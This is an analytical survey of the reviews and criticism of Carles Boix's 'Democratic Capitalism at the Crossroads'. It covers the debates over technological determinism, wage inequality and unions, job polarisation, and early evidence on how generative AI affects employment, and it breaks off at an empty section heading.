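# Reception and criticism of Carles Boix's "Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads"

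## The book's argument and the praise for its historical sweep

*Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019) is a book by Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton University, about how production technology has shaped capitalism and democracy since the Industrial Revolution. Democratic capitalism here means the combination of free markets, elections with universal suffrage and a welfare state. Many nineteenth-century thinkers considered this combination impossible, but it became the normal order in rich Western countries after the Second World War and has come under strain since about 1980. Boix attributes these changes to the kind of worker each period's leading industries needed, and ends with the possible effects of automation and artificial intelligence. Reviewers have admired the book's range but disputed the weight Boix gives to technology.

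The reviews are few and mostly academic. Timur Ergen, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne, wrote the earliest, *Von Manchester über Detroit ins Silicon Valley* (2020), for the German social-science site Soziopolis that January. Torben Iversen and David Soskice (2020), whose rival account of the same history, *Democracy and Prosperity*, also came out in 2019, reviewed Boix in *Perspectives on Politics* in June 2020. In March 2021 the Japanese journal *Ajia Keizai* published Takeshi Kawanaka's review essay *民主主義の現在を理解するための3つの理論* (2021), or "Three theories for understanding democracy today", which compares Boix with Iversen and Soskice and with a third book, on cultural backlash. The historian Kathryn Steen (2022) reviewed the book for *Business History Review*. The one think-tank review, Andrei Rogobete's *Democratic Capitalism at a Crossroads*, comes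 from the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics. It is undated, but Rogobete must have written it in 2021 or later, because he gives 2021 as the book's year of publication. The popular press seems to have ignored the book; the closest thing to coverage is a two-sentence notice in Princeton's alumni magazine (2019).

### From machines to votes

Boix had been building toward this theory for years. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) he used game theory to argue that countries democratize more readily when incomes are more equal and capital can move more easily. In *Political Order and Inequality* (2015) he took the whole of human history as his subject and argued that the type of technology a society invents sets its level of inequality, and through that its political order. Kawanaka reads the 2019 book as the same theory applied to the period since the Industrial Revolution. The chain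 has four steps:

1. Firms in search of higher productivity adopt a new production technology and substitute machines for some of their workers.
2. The new machines change which labor is complementary to capital, meaning the kind of worker whose output and pay rise when firms add machines or other capital.
3. The shift in demand changes employment, wages and the distribution of income. It also changes how much employers stand to gain from public goods such as schooling.
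4. The new distribution of income changes politics: who gets the vote, how far apart the parties stand, and whether the losers still trust the people who govern them.

Most of the theory depends on the second step. A spinning machine that untrained workers can operate raises demand for them and ruins artisans. An assembly plant needs people who can read, run the equipment and repair it. Both are automation, but they push wages and inequality in opposite directions, so Boix does not treat capitalism as one thing. In a 2022 summary for a London School of Economics blog, which shares the book's title, he writes of "different capitalisms", each with its own technology and the labor that complements it.

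Boix also uses the idea to settle an old disagreement. Karl Marx, John Stuart Mill and the conservative historian Thomas Macaulay all believed that universal suffrage could not coexist with private property and a market economy. A century later, the sociologist Daniel Bell saw a rough consensus in the West on the welfare state, the mixed economy and political pluralism. Writers today worry about populism and democratic collapse. Boix argues that all of them are at least partly right because each was describing a different form of capitalism.

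### Manchester, Detroit, Silicon Valley

Manchester capitalism is the economy of the first industrial revolution, with the textile mill as its model. Mill owners replaced artisans with unskilled workers at low wages, and living standards fell, at least in the new industrial towns. Incomes were very unequal. Boix's figures on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it), are far higher for the nineteenth century than for the middle of the twentieth. Boix writes that where governments extended the vote at all, they extended it only as far as the well-to-do urban classes.

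Boix presented the book in 2020 at a webinar of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with the economist Tim Besley as discussant. GovAI's published transcript, *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, contains Boix's talk but not Besley's remarks. In the talk, Boix is more careful about this period than his basic scheme suggests, noting that scholars still disagree over whether mechanization caused the fall in wages or merely coincided with it. Ergen points out that Boix finds winners in this period, a "labor aristocracy" of clerks, engineers and skilled workers above the precarious mass. According to Ergen, Boix also gives politics a real role in this stage, arguing that the threat of revolution pushed European elites to extend the vote gradually, and with it some public care for workers' welfare.

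Detroit capitalism began around the turn of the twentieth century with electricity, interchangeable parts and factories that engineers laid out in the order of the work. Henry Ford's car plant is its symbol, but Boix also applies the idea to other industries, for example to the machines that made tobacco products in batches. Demand for wholly unskilled labor shrank as firms sought semiskilled and skilled workers to watch over, maintain and repair the machinery. Large companies also needed office staff and salespeople. Employers had a reason to pay for reliable, literate workers because the machines depended on them. Rogobete highlights the chapter's account of how Ford opened a school to teach English to newly arrived immigrants and set up a "Sociological Department" of about two hundred employees to see that his workers lived thriftily and kept themselves clean.

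In *Capitalismo democrático*, the Colombian economist Luis Armando Blanco (2024) reproduces Boix's figures for output per hour worked, in 1990 dollars. Between 1913 and 1973, output per hour rose from 5.12 to 23.72 dollars in the United States, more than four and a half times as much. It rose from 3.12 to 16.21 dollars in Western Europe and from 1.08 to 11.57 in Japan. Much of the gain went into wages. Blanco describes the 1948 agreement in which General Motors and its union tied annual raises to labor productivity and the price index, which other industries soon copied. Inequality had already fallen steeply by then. In the series Boix uses for the United States, Britain and Japan, the Gini index falls from its nineteenth-century highs during the first half of the twentieth century and does not rise again until about 1970 or 1980.

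In Boix's account, the politics of the Detroit era followed from its economics. A broad and fairly well-paid working class had less reason to want revolution, and the rich had less to fear from its votes. Parties competed for voters in the middle. By Boix's measure, based on election manifestos, the center-right and the social democrats moved closer together until the late 1980s. Until the early 1970s, only about 15 percent of Western European voters abstained, so few, he told the GovAI audience, that hardly any scholars studied abstention.

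Silicon Valley capitalism dates from the 1970s, when the cost of computing began to collapse. Computers took over routine work, the kind people can write down as explicit rules, this time in offices as much as in factories. Cheap communication and transport also let companies move low-wage production to developing countries. The new technology complemented the work of highly educated people, while the semiskilled operators and clerks who had made up the Detroit middle class lost ground. Economists still dispute how much of the rise in inequality this explains.

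In Boix's account of how inequality led to populism, disaffection with politicians came first. In the mid-1960s about 60 percent of Americans believed that politicians cared what people like them thought. By the time of the book about 20 percent did, and in Britain in 2014 the figure was 10 percent. For a long while, disaffected voters abstained rather than vote for anyone new. Abstention in Western Europe rose to about a third, with the young and the poor heavily overrepresented among those who did not vote.

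This delay explains why the established parties barely reacted for thirty years. Combined support for the center-left and center-right fell from about 70 percent of the whole electorate in the post-war decades to about 45 percent. But their share of the votes cast stayed near 80 percent until the financial crisis of 2007–2008, so parties that looked only at votes had no cause for alarm. Boix allows that fiscal constraints may also have limited what the parties could do, as aging populations drew more in pensions. After the crisis, new politicians appealed to nonvoters with promises to undo globalization in trade and immigration. Voters in the lowest income groups supported such parties at two or three times the rate of those in the highest. Boix dislikes the word "populist" for these movements and prefers to call them nationalist or anti-globalization.

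One of Boix's own examples fits his argument poorly. In Finland, about 40 percent of voters thought that politicians cared about people like them, and that share was rising while it fell in larger countries, even though Finnish firms had the same computers as firms elsewhere. Boix suggests that small countries keep their representatives closer to their voters. That may well be right, but this explanation relies on institutions rather than technology.

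### Between the optimists and the pessimists

Predictions that machines will make workers redundant are about as old as factories, and Boix places the current argument about AI in that history. Marx represents the pessimists, since he expected technical progress to end in monopoly and the misery of the working class. The optimists are represented by John Maynard Keynes, who imagined in his essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" a future in which three hours of work a day would be enough. Boix sides with neither camp, and at the GovAI webinar he supported this position with a chart by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of published guesses about when AI would replace human activity. The dates range from about 2020 to the end of the century, and some forecasters have changed theirs more than once.

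Boix offers a set of scenarios rather than a prediction. They depend on four unknowns: which workers firms will want, how far the supply of skills can adjust, how concentrated the ownership of capital becomes, and how governments respond. He writes that the consequences of today's technology "are not set in stone", in a passage that Rogobete quotes as the book's thesis. He leans toward optimism about democracy's survival, mainly because rich countries can afford to compensate the losers.

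Ergen objects to how Boix repeatedly cites the failed forecasts of earlier generations as a warning to forecasters now, and doubts that a forecast should be judged by whether it came true. Boix's own account of Manchester gives the objection force. If political counter-movements saved the workers from general misery, the people who predicted misery may have been right about the mechanism and helped to provoke the response.

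### A synthesis, and its cost

Much of the praise is for the book's breadth. Ergen sees its great strength in how Boix combines research on elections, political economy, economics and the history of technology, and he expects readers from outside these fields to find it especially valuable. Blanco, whose article is a study of democratic capitalism rather than a review, calls the book "una extraordinaria exposición histórica" (an extraordinary historical account) before contrasting it with Paul Krugman's more political explanation of inequality.

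Kawanaka's praise is narrower. He writes that the book's logic is concise and easy to follow: technology changes the economy, the economy changes the relations between classes, and conflict between classes shapes political institutions. He is praising the argument's clarity without necessarily agreeing with it, and he goes on to ask whether causes in politics flow in only one direction.

Rogobete finds the book well written, thoroughly researched, free of the clichés that surround technology, and satisfactorily objective, because Boix gives the counterarguments along with his own case. Ergen likes this balance much less. In his view, Boix takes other scholars' strong theses, arranges them as a quarrel between optimists and pessimists, and then weighs and qualifies them in the jargon of scientific neutrality, without making a sharp argument of his own.

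That second charge applies only to what the book says about the future. Boix does hedge there, and Rogobete himself found the book's arguments against a universal basic income more persuasive than those in favor. But Boix is direct about the past. Ergen quotes his claim that production structure and productivity trends "govern" wage growth and the narrowing of wage gaps, a very strong thesis that many of Boix's colleagues reject.

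Ergen's other, more damaging complaint is that the historical passages are surprisingly superficial, given how much good history Boix could have drawn on. He cites those on the origins of Silicon Valley and the three decades of growth after 1945. The three stages are not new either. They match the periods that the regulation school, a tradition in political economy, has long called Fordism and post-Fordism. Boix also tells the story from the most productive places of each age. Ergen would like to see as much attention to decayed industrial towns and the badly paid service jobs that scholars seldom study, since a large share of citizens experience capitalism there and have no contact with technology firms.

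A book that covers two centuries in 272 pages has to be thin in places, and a reader who wants an introduction may gladly accept that. The thinness is a bigger problem for Boix's causal claim. Most of the Detroit chapter, as Ergen describes it, consists of charts in which productivity, growth, equality, schooling and political moderation all rise together across the rich countries after the war. These charts fit Boix's theory, but they would look much the same if unions, governments or the war itself had caused these changes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a closer history of particular firms and countries.

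## The charge that technology explains too much

Technological determinism is the view that technology causes economic and political change, while politics does little to shape technology. Ergen, Kawanaka, and Iversen and Soskice all raise some form of this charge against Boix. The charge covers three claims, which are that technology develops independently of politics, that it determines the distribution of wages, and that the distribution of wages determines politics. Boix largely assumes that technology develops independently. He argues at length that it determines the distribution of wages, though only over the medium to long run. He is least consistent on whether that distribution determines politics.

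Ergen finds Boix inconsistent. In his summary, Boix complains that other scholars underestimate both the effects of technology and the scope for political choice, yet technology drives almost everything in the Detroit chapter. Boix writes in his introduction that the effects of new technology will depend on "the institutional and political strategies we follow". In the Detroit chapter, however, he says that production and productivity "govern" wages, and adds "rather than institutional factors". These statements are compatible if technology determines the drawbacks of each policy and governments choose which drawbacks to accept. Boix takes roughly this view of the years since the 1970s, when politics "probably mattered", but mostly in how governments responded to changes already under way. This view still puts technology first, which his critics dispute.

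### War, unions and wages

Scholars usually credit war or trade unions with reducing wage inequality between the First World War and the 1970s, and Boix tries to rule out both explanations. He measures wage inequality by dividing the share of national income going to the richest tenth, excluding the top 1 percent, by the share going to the bottom 99 percent. He leaves out the top 1 percent because most of their income comes from capital.

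Between 1913 and the mid-1920s, this ratio rose in the countries that fought and dropped markedly in the neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if war had been the great leveler. During and after the Second World War it fell slightly in both groups. Boix oddly counts Japan and Portugal as nonparticipants in the First World War, although both entered it. The measure also excludes the people whom war hurt most financially. Boix accepts that the wars devastated owners of capital; the top 1 percent's share of national income fell from about 20 percent in 1913 to 10 percent in 1945.

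To test the role of unions, Boix compares countries where employers and workers negotiated wages nationally or by industry with countries where they negotiated firm by firm. Inequality fell in both groups, but sooner in the firm-by-firm countries, and by the 1960s the groups' inequality ratios differed by only about 0.02. He also follows countries for fifteen years before and after they centralized their bargaining, and finds no break in the trend. This is good evidence that centralized bargaining did not cause the leveling, but weaker evidence about unions themselves, because they grew stronger nearly everywhere in these decades. Boix admits that he cannot dismiss their part in raising wages.

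The sentence with "govern" ends a short case study of Sweden. In the 1960s and 1970s Sweden followed a plan by two union economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, under which people in similar jobs received the same pay whether or not their employer could afford it. In 1970 wages in the top tenth were 56 percent higher than wages in the bottom tenth. By 1980 the gap was 34 percent, compared with 210 percent in the United States. But manufacturing profits fell, productivity growth lagged behind the rest of Western Europe, and skilled workers objected to the narrow pay scales. In the early 1980s employers pulled out of national bargaining.

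One country over two decades is weak evidence for a general law. The words "in the medium to long run" also make the law hard to refute, because any policy that eventually ends can count as a short-run departure. Boix's own figures include a departure that lasted about forty years. Countries with centralized bargaining began to move toward more equal wages in the second half of the 1960s, and just before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 earnings inequality was still 25 percent higher in countries with decentralized bargaining. Boix argues that the more equal countries had fewer jobs as a result. Even so, institutions made a large difference to wages for most of a working life.

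### Votes, schools and moderation

Education is the other half of Boix's explanation of how technology affects votes, because Detroit technology could raise ordinary workers' pay only if enough of them had the right skills. He compares each country's inequality with the share of its men who had completed primary school ten years earlier. Moving from a barely educated male workforce to a fully educated one is associated with a fall in the inequality ratio from about 0.31 to 0.24.

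Governments expanded schooling partly for political reasons. Teaching the unskilled takes money from people who already have an education, so Boix expects it mainly where the uneducated can vote. In the nineteenth century, countries with universal male suffrage, except for the United States, had hardly more pupils in secondary school than other countries. They pulled ahead after the First World War, and by the middle of the twentieth century they had twice as many on average. Boix infers that democracy expanded schooling only once the economy needed educated workers. Politics therefore helped shape the wage distribution that the book uses to explain politics. This is the least deterministic part of the book, and it comes a few pages after the sentence with "govern".

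Boix's argument is weaker when it moves from wages back to politics. He denies that the future holds any "unique, predetermined social and political outcome", pointing to established democratic institutions and capable bureaucracies as well as to wealth. His account of the past is much more deterministic. Ergen calls his treatment of the postwar decades structuralist, because rising living standards alone seem to win every class over to democracy and capitalism.

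The book's American figures fit together less neatly. Boix uses scores that Nolan McCarty and colleagues calculated from congressional votes. By these scores, the distance between the two parties in the House of Representatives fell by about half between 1895 and 1933, from 0.89 to 0.47. But by Boix's ratio, American earnings inequality rose to a peak in 1932 and fell substantially only in the 1940s, so most of the political moderation came before most of the leveling. Skilled building workers' pay advantage over laborers had been shrinking since the 1910s, however, so the order of events depends partly on which series is used. Boix can also point to living standards, which had been rising for decades, but in that case growth explains the moderation better than equality does.

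### Who made the knowledge economy

Iversen and Soskice direct their objection at the start of the chain, where new technology appears. Iversen and Soskice, in *Advanced Capitalist Democracies*, a draft introduction to their book, describe a pessimistic literature in which globalization and neoliberal ideas have weakened the democratic state. They borrow the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen's phrase for this view, "markets against politics", and they reject it. Their case against Boix, in their 2020 review, has four premises:

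1. Computers do not create a knowledge economy by themselves. Firms also need suitable rules on finance, competition and trade, and a large supply of graduates.
2. Governments created these conditions through deliberate reforms.
3. They did so because voters wanted them to, both the educated and those who hoped to join the educated.
4. Where such institutions are missing, expertise is not enough. The Soviet Union had computing expertise but could not build a knowledge economy with it.

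If all this is right, much of what Boix treats as the effect of technology is the effect of democratic politics.

The premises about conditions and governments are hard to deny, and Boix supplies evidence for them. He describes how governments deepened globalization by founding the World Trade Organization, signing the North American Free Trade Agreement and enlarging the European Union, and how they loosened labor markets and competition policy. Yet when he explains job losses, he traces globalization to cheap transport and communication. Policy and technology surely both played a part, since cheap shipping is of limited use to an exporter who faces a high tariff.

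The premise about voters is less secure. Governments may have reformed under pressure from firms or foreign competitors and won voters' approval afterwards. The Soviet Union is a strong case against the view that inventions are sufficient, but Boix's theory begins with profit-seeking private firms, so he can accept that computers would have different effects in a planned economy. The Soviet failure also cannot show that a knowledge economy needs democracy, because the Soviet Union lacked markets as well as elections.

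Boix makes his counterarguments in his paired review of *Democracy and Prosperity*, mostly by attacking the rival theory without defending his own. He points out that nineteenth-century capitalists opposed mass suffrage, which counts against any natural alliance between capitalism and democracy but does not show who made the knowledge economy a century later. He also notes that Britain and Germany, with their differently organized economies, democratized within months of each other in 1918. That is a problem for theories that trace democracy to each country's own economic institutions. It is also a problem for Boix, because the obvious shared causes, both of which he describes in the book, are the end of the war and the fear of revolution, and neither is a production technology.

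His argument from dictatorships partly answers the objection. Capitalism thrived under authoritarian rule in southern Europe and East Asia, so it can evidently do without democratic voters. A footnote by Kawanaka strengthens the point. Iversen and Soskice list South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore among the economies that joined the advanced capitalist democracies, but all three were still strongly authoritarian when they left the middle-income group, and Singapore hardly counts as a democracy now. These cases weaken the premise about voters but not the one about governments, because an authoritarian state that reforms its schools and markets is also making political choices.

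### Reagan, Thatcher and six pages of rivals

If governments helped create the new economy, their reforms might also explain its inequality. The political scientist Adam Przeworski describes the program of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher as a planned "offensive by the Right". In his view, it ended a compromise in which unions restrained their wage demands, firms reinvested their profits and governments paid for a generous welfare state. Boix replies that employment changed in the same way whichever party was in power. Middle-wage jobs declined and high-wage jobs multiplied in France and Sweden as well as in the United States, and median earnings stalled across the West.

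This reply has a serious weakness. Governments of the left and right both made such reforms, so comparing them cannot show what the reforms did. One of Boix's own examples is the German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens under Gerhard Schröder, which cut support for the long-term unemployed in the mid-2000s. Przeworski also holds that think tanks and American influence in the international financial institutions spread the program abroad, so he would expect similar changes in many countries. Boix would need to compare countries by which reforms they adopted and when.

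Boix has a better answer to Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who blame a wealthy elite that bent American policy to its advantage. The top 1 percent's share of national income in the United States rose from around 8 percent before the early 1980s to 17.5 percent in 2010. In Britain it rose from under 6 percent in 1978 to 15 percent in 2007. In France, Germany and Japan it stayed flat or fell, yet wages in the lower half stagnated in almost all these economies. A mainly Anglo-American elite is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole shift. Technology doesn't explain the rise in top incomes well either, since computers spread through all five countries. Boix lists American rule changes that may have mattered, including a 1979 decision that let pension funds make riskier investments and the repeal of the law separating commercial from investment banks. He calls the evidence for elite capture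 "mixed" and adds that computing made the financial sector more productive.

The third rival is the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who thinks capitalism is heading for collapse. He argues that governments have delayed this since the 1970s by running up public debt, then encouraging private debt, and finally printing money, and that each step worsened their finances. Boix objects that financial policy cannot explain the changes in jobs and wages, and that rich countries differ widely in their financial health.

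Ergen complains that Boix dismisses Streeck, Przeworski, and Hacker and Pierson in just six pages because they overlook what he takes to be the inescapable effect of technology. Ergen argues that this makes neoliberal policy look like a sensible adjustment to a changed economy when it may have been a political break. The complaint is fairest in the case of Przeworski, whose argument Boix's evidence does not address. Iversen and Soskice have not settled the matter either. Cyril Benoît, responding to Iversen's 2019 lecture for the French university Sciences Po, considers their optimistic account sound and original, but not necessarily more convincing than Streeck's or Thomas Piketty's.

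### One-way causes and loops

Kawanaka sees the deepest difference between the two 2019 books in how they explain causation. Boix treats technology as a fully independent variable, which affects everything later in the causal chain but is not affected by any of it. Iversen and Soskice describe an equilibrium, a state that none of the main participants has a reason to leave. The educated middle class casts the deciding votes, so governments promote the knowledge economy. That class benefits from these policies and keeps voting for them. The rest of the majority comes from people who hope to rise through education or who profit indirectly.

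Kawanaka observes that an arrangement that keeps reproducing itself gives little reason to expect change. Iversen and Soskice therefore need an outside cause to explain why the Detroit economy ended, and new technology is the natural candidate. Boix's one-way chain of causes, which starts with technology, should work wherever the technology goes, but Kawanaka points out that many newer democracies have acquired a middle class of factory and office workers without the political stability that Boix associates with Detroit. Boix better explains why economies change, while Iversen and Soskice better explain why some countries can build a knowledge economy from inventions that others also have.

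*The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023), an August 2023 conference paper, keeps the thesis but softens it. It still argues that technology affects democracy through labor and incomes, and a footnote refers readers to the book for the case against war and unions as explanations. Boix does not cite Iversen and Soskice, but he warns against reading the effects of capitalism on democracy "in a deterministic way" and gives prosperity a larger role alongside equality. In data for countries around the world from 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common where incomes are higher and more equal, and higher incomes weaken the harm that inequality does. These correlations support the link between incomes and democracy, but they cannot show that technology produced the inequality.

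Two concessions in the paper matter more than the warning. In a footnote, Boix allows that deregulation may have contributed to rising inequality, which gives policy more weight than his reply to Przeworski did. He also writes that the industrial structure of most European countries was not very different in the late 1940s than in the 1920s, and he credits a pact between capital and labor with pacifying Western Europe and helping to start the postwar boom. If similar industries accompanied democratic collapse in one period and social peace in the other, technology did not determine which occurred. Boix does not explain how this fits with his larger claim about Detroit.

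In the paper, politics can also affect technology itself. Boix expects democracies to respond when technical change harms voters, either by helping workers adapt or by "passing new regulations blocking technological innovation". But the main remedies in the book, such as better schooling, a basic income and shared ownership of capital, take the technology as given.

Governments already try to steer AI, though so far more to hold back foreign rivals than to help their own workers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Governments therefore help decide which countries can buy the equipment, so the technology is not wholly external to politics. But Boix's theory depends on which workers the technology favors once firms adopt it, and export controls are not evidence that governments can choose that.

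## The dispute over jobs and wages, before and after generative AI

Boix explains which workers benefit from computers by separating routine work, such as bookkeeping, billing and repetitive assembly, from everything else. In the 1950s AT&T employed several hundred thousand operators to connect telephone calls, and four decades later machines routed every call. Computers made little headway in cleaning, cooking or nursing the sick, which people do using tacit knowledge that nobody has managed to write down. The same was true of managing, designing and persuading, but computers made the people who did that work more productive.

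Ergen places the core of Boix's account of Silicon Valley capitalism in the tradition of research on skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for educated workers relative to others. Boix adds polarization, in which jobs grow at both ends of the pay scale and shrink in the middle. By his figures, the share of the U.S. working-age population in routine manual jobs fell from 23.2 percent in 1979 to 15.1 percent in 2014. The share in non-routine jobs rose from 29.9 to 40.5 percent, with manual work accounting for about a third of the increase. Middle-wage occupations also declined in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Britain between 1993 and 2010.

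Wages also became more unequal. After inflation, American men who had dropped out of high school earned 7 percent less in 2012 than their counterparts in 1963, while men with a bachelor's degree earned 40 percent more and men with postgraduate degrees about twice as much. Boix attributes this partly to demand and partly to the supply of workers. Clerks and machinists who lost their jobs competed for worse-paid ones, and slower growth in the number of American graduates after the 1970s kept graduates' pay high.

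The American pattern has since changed. David Autor, an economist whose research Boix relies on, told the podcast host Yascha Mounk in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal* that wages in the bottom half of the distribution have grown fairly strongly since about 2015. Before the pandemic, pay gaps narrowed mainly in states that raised their minimum wage. Afterwards, a shortage of workers narrowed them across the country. Polarization therefore describes the period from 1980 to about 2010 better than the decade that followed, even though firms kept using computers.

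### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

In her review, Steen reports that the book attributes about 80 percent of job losses in the United States and about 60 percent in the European Union to automation. The numbers come from the Dutch economists Bart Los, Marcel Timmer and Gaaitzen de Vries, whose 2014 results Boix reproduces. They used international input-output tables, which record what industries in each country buy from one another, to divide the change in demand for labor between 1995 and 2008 into three parts.

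| Millions of jobs, 1995–2008 | Labor-saving technology | Relocation of production | Consumption | Net change | Technology's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 EU members | −16.8 | −11.4 | +54.4 | +26.3 | 60% |
| United States | −29.8 | −8.0 | +55.6 | +17.8 | 79% |
| Japan | −5.0 | −2.5 | +3.7 | −3.8 | 67% |

The percentages therefore apply only to gross losses, before counting the jobs that higher consumption created. Total employment grew by 26 million in the EU countries and by almost 18 million in the United States. The first column, "Automation", is broader than its name and covers any change that lets a firm produce the same output with fewer workers. The figures also don't cleanly separate technology from globalization, because Boix attributes part of the relocation to new technology.

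The breakdown by skill is awkward for Boix because, by this measure, medium-skilled jobs shrank most in the United States but not in Europe. In the United States, 24.2 million of the 29.8 million jobs lost were medium-skilled. In Europe, technology removed 20.7 million low-skilled jobs and only 5.1 million medium-skilled ones, and it appears to have added about 9 million highly skilled ones. The printed table shows that last figure as a loss of 8.9 million, but this looks like a misprint, since the text describes a gain of 9 million and the European total adds up only if the figure is a gain. Boix's other European evidence does show a shrinking middle, but it sorts jobs by pay rather than skill.

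Job losses that are small relative to the national workforce can still do great damage. Autor told Mounk that the United States lost about four million manufacturing jobs, not all of them to Chinese competition, in the seven years or so after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The workforce is more than 150 million, but the losses fell on particular towns and industries, where people could not find other factory work. Many ended up in much worse-paid service jobs or stopped working.

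### Jobs or equality

Boix argues that the effect of computers on jobs and inequality in rich countries depended on each country's "social wage", a floor below which it lets nobody's income fall. This floor may be a legal minimum wage, a rate that unions negotiate, or unemployment benefit. In the Detroit era, even the least skilled workers earned more than the floor. Computers and foreign competition then lowered the market value of less skilled work and raised the value of highly skilled work. An employer will not offer a job worth nine dollars an hour if the floor is twelve, so countries with a high floor had fewer jobs, while those with a low floor had more inequality.

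Boix's main evidence is a chart of fourteen countries that compares growth in private-sector jobs between the late 1970s and about 2000 with the gap between high and low earners in 2003–2005. Private employment grew by 38 percent in the United States, where the gap was wide. In Sweden, where the gap was narrow, the number of jobs stayed at about 2.9 million. Boix calls the pattern "straightforward" and treats Australia as an exception because of its natural resources boom.

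Ergen thinks Boix accepts the trade-off without weighing the evidence for it. He points to Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which political economists have discussed as countries that may combine efficiency with equality. Boix mentions all three but does not treat them as exceptions, and the chart leaves out Denmark and the Netherlands.

Whether they are exceptions depends on what one counts. Sweden fits Boix's rule for private employment, but his own table of total employment shows that 75.6 percent of working-age Swedes had a job in 2007, compared with 74.7 percent of Americans. The figure was 78.4 percent in Norway and, in 2010, 75.3 percent in Denmark. The Scandinavian countries reached these levels by hiring nurses, teachers and other public employees at the taxpayer's expense. The Netherlands made part-time work attractive through the tax system, and by the early 2010s three-quarters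 of Dutch women worked fewer than 36 hours a week. Equality therefore involved trade-offs in these countries, but it did not bring mass unemployment.

A correlation across fourteen countries cannot show that the United States would have had fewer jobs with a higher minimum wage, because the countries differed in much else, most obviously population. Boix's chart tracks the number of jobs, and countries with more people of working age usually add more jobs whatever their wage policy. His employment table implies that the American working-age population grew by about 27 percent between 1983 and 2007, while the Swedish one grew by only a little over a tenth in the longer period from 1975. That alone could account for a good part of the gap in job growth between the two countries. The chart also measures inequality after most of the job growth had occurred, so it provides little evidence of which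 came first.

Boix concedes in a note that the trade-off holds only while the distribution of skills stays the same. A country that trains its least skilled workers well enough can keep a high wage floor without pricing them out of work. The Danish and Dutch cases might then fit his theory, but only a study of what those countries did about skills could settle that.

### What happened to the middle class

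Iversen and Soskice dispute the idea that the new economy left the middle class behind. They argue that the middle class kept its relative net income, meaning its income after taxes and benefits compared with that of the rest of society. Boix cites OECD work on stagnant median incomes, which are a different measure. A middle-income household can keep the same position relative to the average and still have no more to spend than it had thirty years earlier if the average has not grown. Taxes and benefits can also protect a family's net income while its members' wages stagnate.

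The two sides also disagree on substance. Boix writes that the incomes of the bottom half in Germany, Japan and the United States stayed flat for nearly four decades, while those of the richest tenth in advanced economies grew by more than 60 percent in the twenty years before 2007. If these figures are right, the middle must have fallen behind the top, at least before taxes. Settling the matter would require a single series of net household income for each country, both in constant prices and relative to the average.

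Wage stagnation is also less general than Boix suggests. His chart of men's gross wages in five countries, adjusted for inflation, runs from 1975 to the 2000s. The median wage fell by 8 percent in the United States but rose by 16 percent in Japan, 20 percent in France, 44 percent in Sweden and 67 percent in Britain. Boix describes the gains outside America as slow, below 1 percent a year, but Britain's wages clearly grew faster than that. A few pages earlier he presents a chart based on different data, in which British median earnings hardly change, and he does not reconcile the two.

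The evidence of disappointment is stronger for the United States, and it does not depend on comparisons with the rich. About 90 percent of Americans born in the 1940s earned more at thirty than their parents had at that age, but barely half of those born in the 1980s did. People who compare themselves with their parents have good reason to feel they lost something, even if their place in the income distribution is the same.

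Ergen accuses Boix of overlooking the cleaners, kitchen staff and home carers below this middle class. The omission matters for Boix's theory as well as his historical account, because many service workers are neither complementary to machines nor replaced by them. Their wages depend largely on how many other people want the same jobs and on the minimum wage, so the American gains since 2015 could happen without any change in technology. Autor still considers many of these jobs insecure and poorly paid, with little reward for experience.

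### When machines do non-routine work

Boix wrote in 2019 that computers had "hardly replaced nonroutine jobs". He expected automation to reach the least qualified workers first, and relied on a study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They rated about seven hundred occupations by how much dexterity, originality and social skill each required, which they considered the main obstacles to computerization. They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, mostly in transport, office support and production. Highly paid and highly skilled work appeared the safest. Boix warned that such estimates varied enormously, and noted that another team had put the share of highly automatable jobs in rich countries at 9 percent.

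Boix made an explicit exception for machine learning, in which a computer works out its own procedure from examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours without any human knowledge of strategy and then beat the best conventional program. Boix saw "a distinct possibility" that people would become superfluous in a wider range of tasks, and thought creative work might follow routine work. In his review, Rogobete likewise qualified the line about non-routine jobs by adding that machine learning might be changing this.

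With generative AI, the automation of non-routine work has gone from the exception to the main case. Autor explained to Mounk that people cannot state the rules for telling a funny joke or making a persuasive argument, but AI can learn to do both from examples. Whether work is routine therefore no longer determines whether a machine can do it, although the distinction may still describe much of what happened before 2022.

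Early studies of employment disagree about how much has changed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and followed workers of different ages within the same firms. In the August 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and pay had barely changed.

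Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers who used them. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but the estimates ruled out an average change in earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent.

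These results can be reconciled. The Danish study compares people who already have jobs, according to whether they and their employers took up chatbots. Most of those people would be unaffected if their firm stopped hiring graduates. The American study is better suited to finding a fall in hiring, but other factors could more easily explain its results, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues account for shocks to individual firms, and the pattern remains when they exclude technology companies. This makes AI a plausible cause but does not prove it. Both data sets end before 2026, so they show the effects of weaker and less independent systems than firms can buy now.

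### The case of software developers

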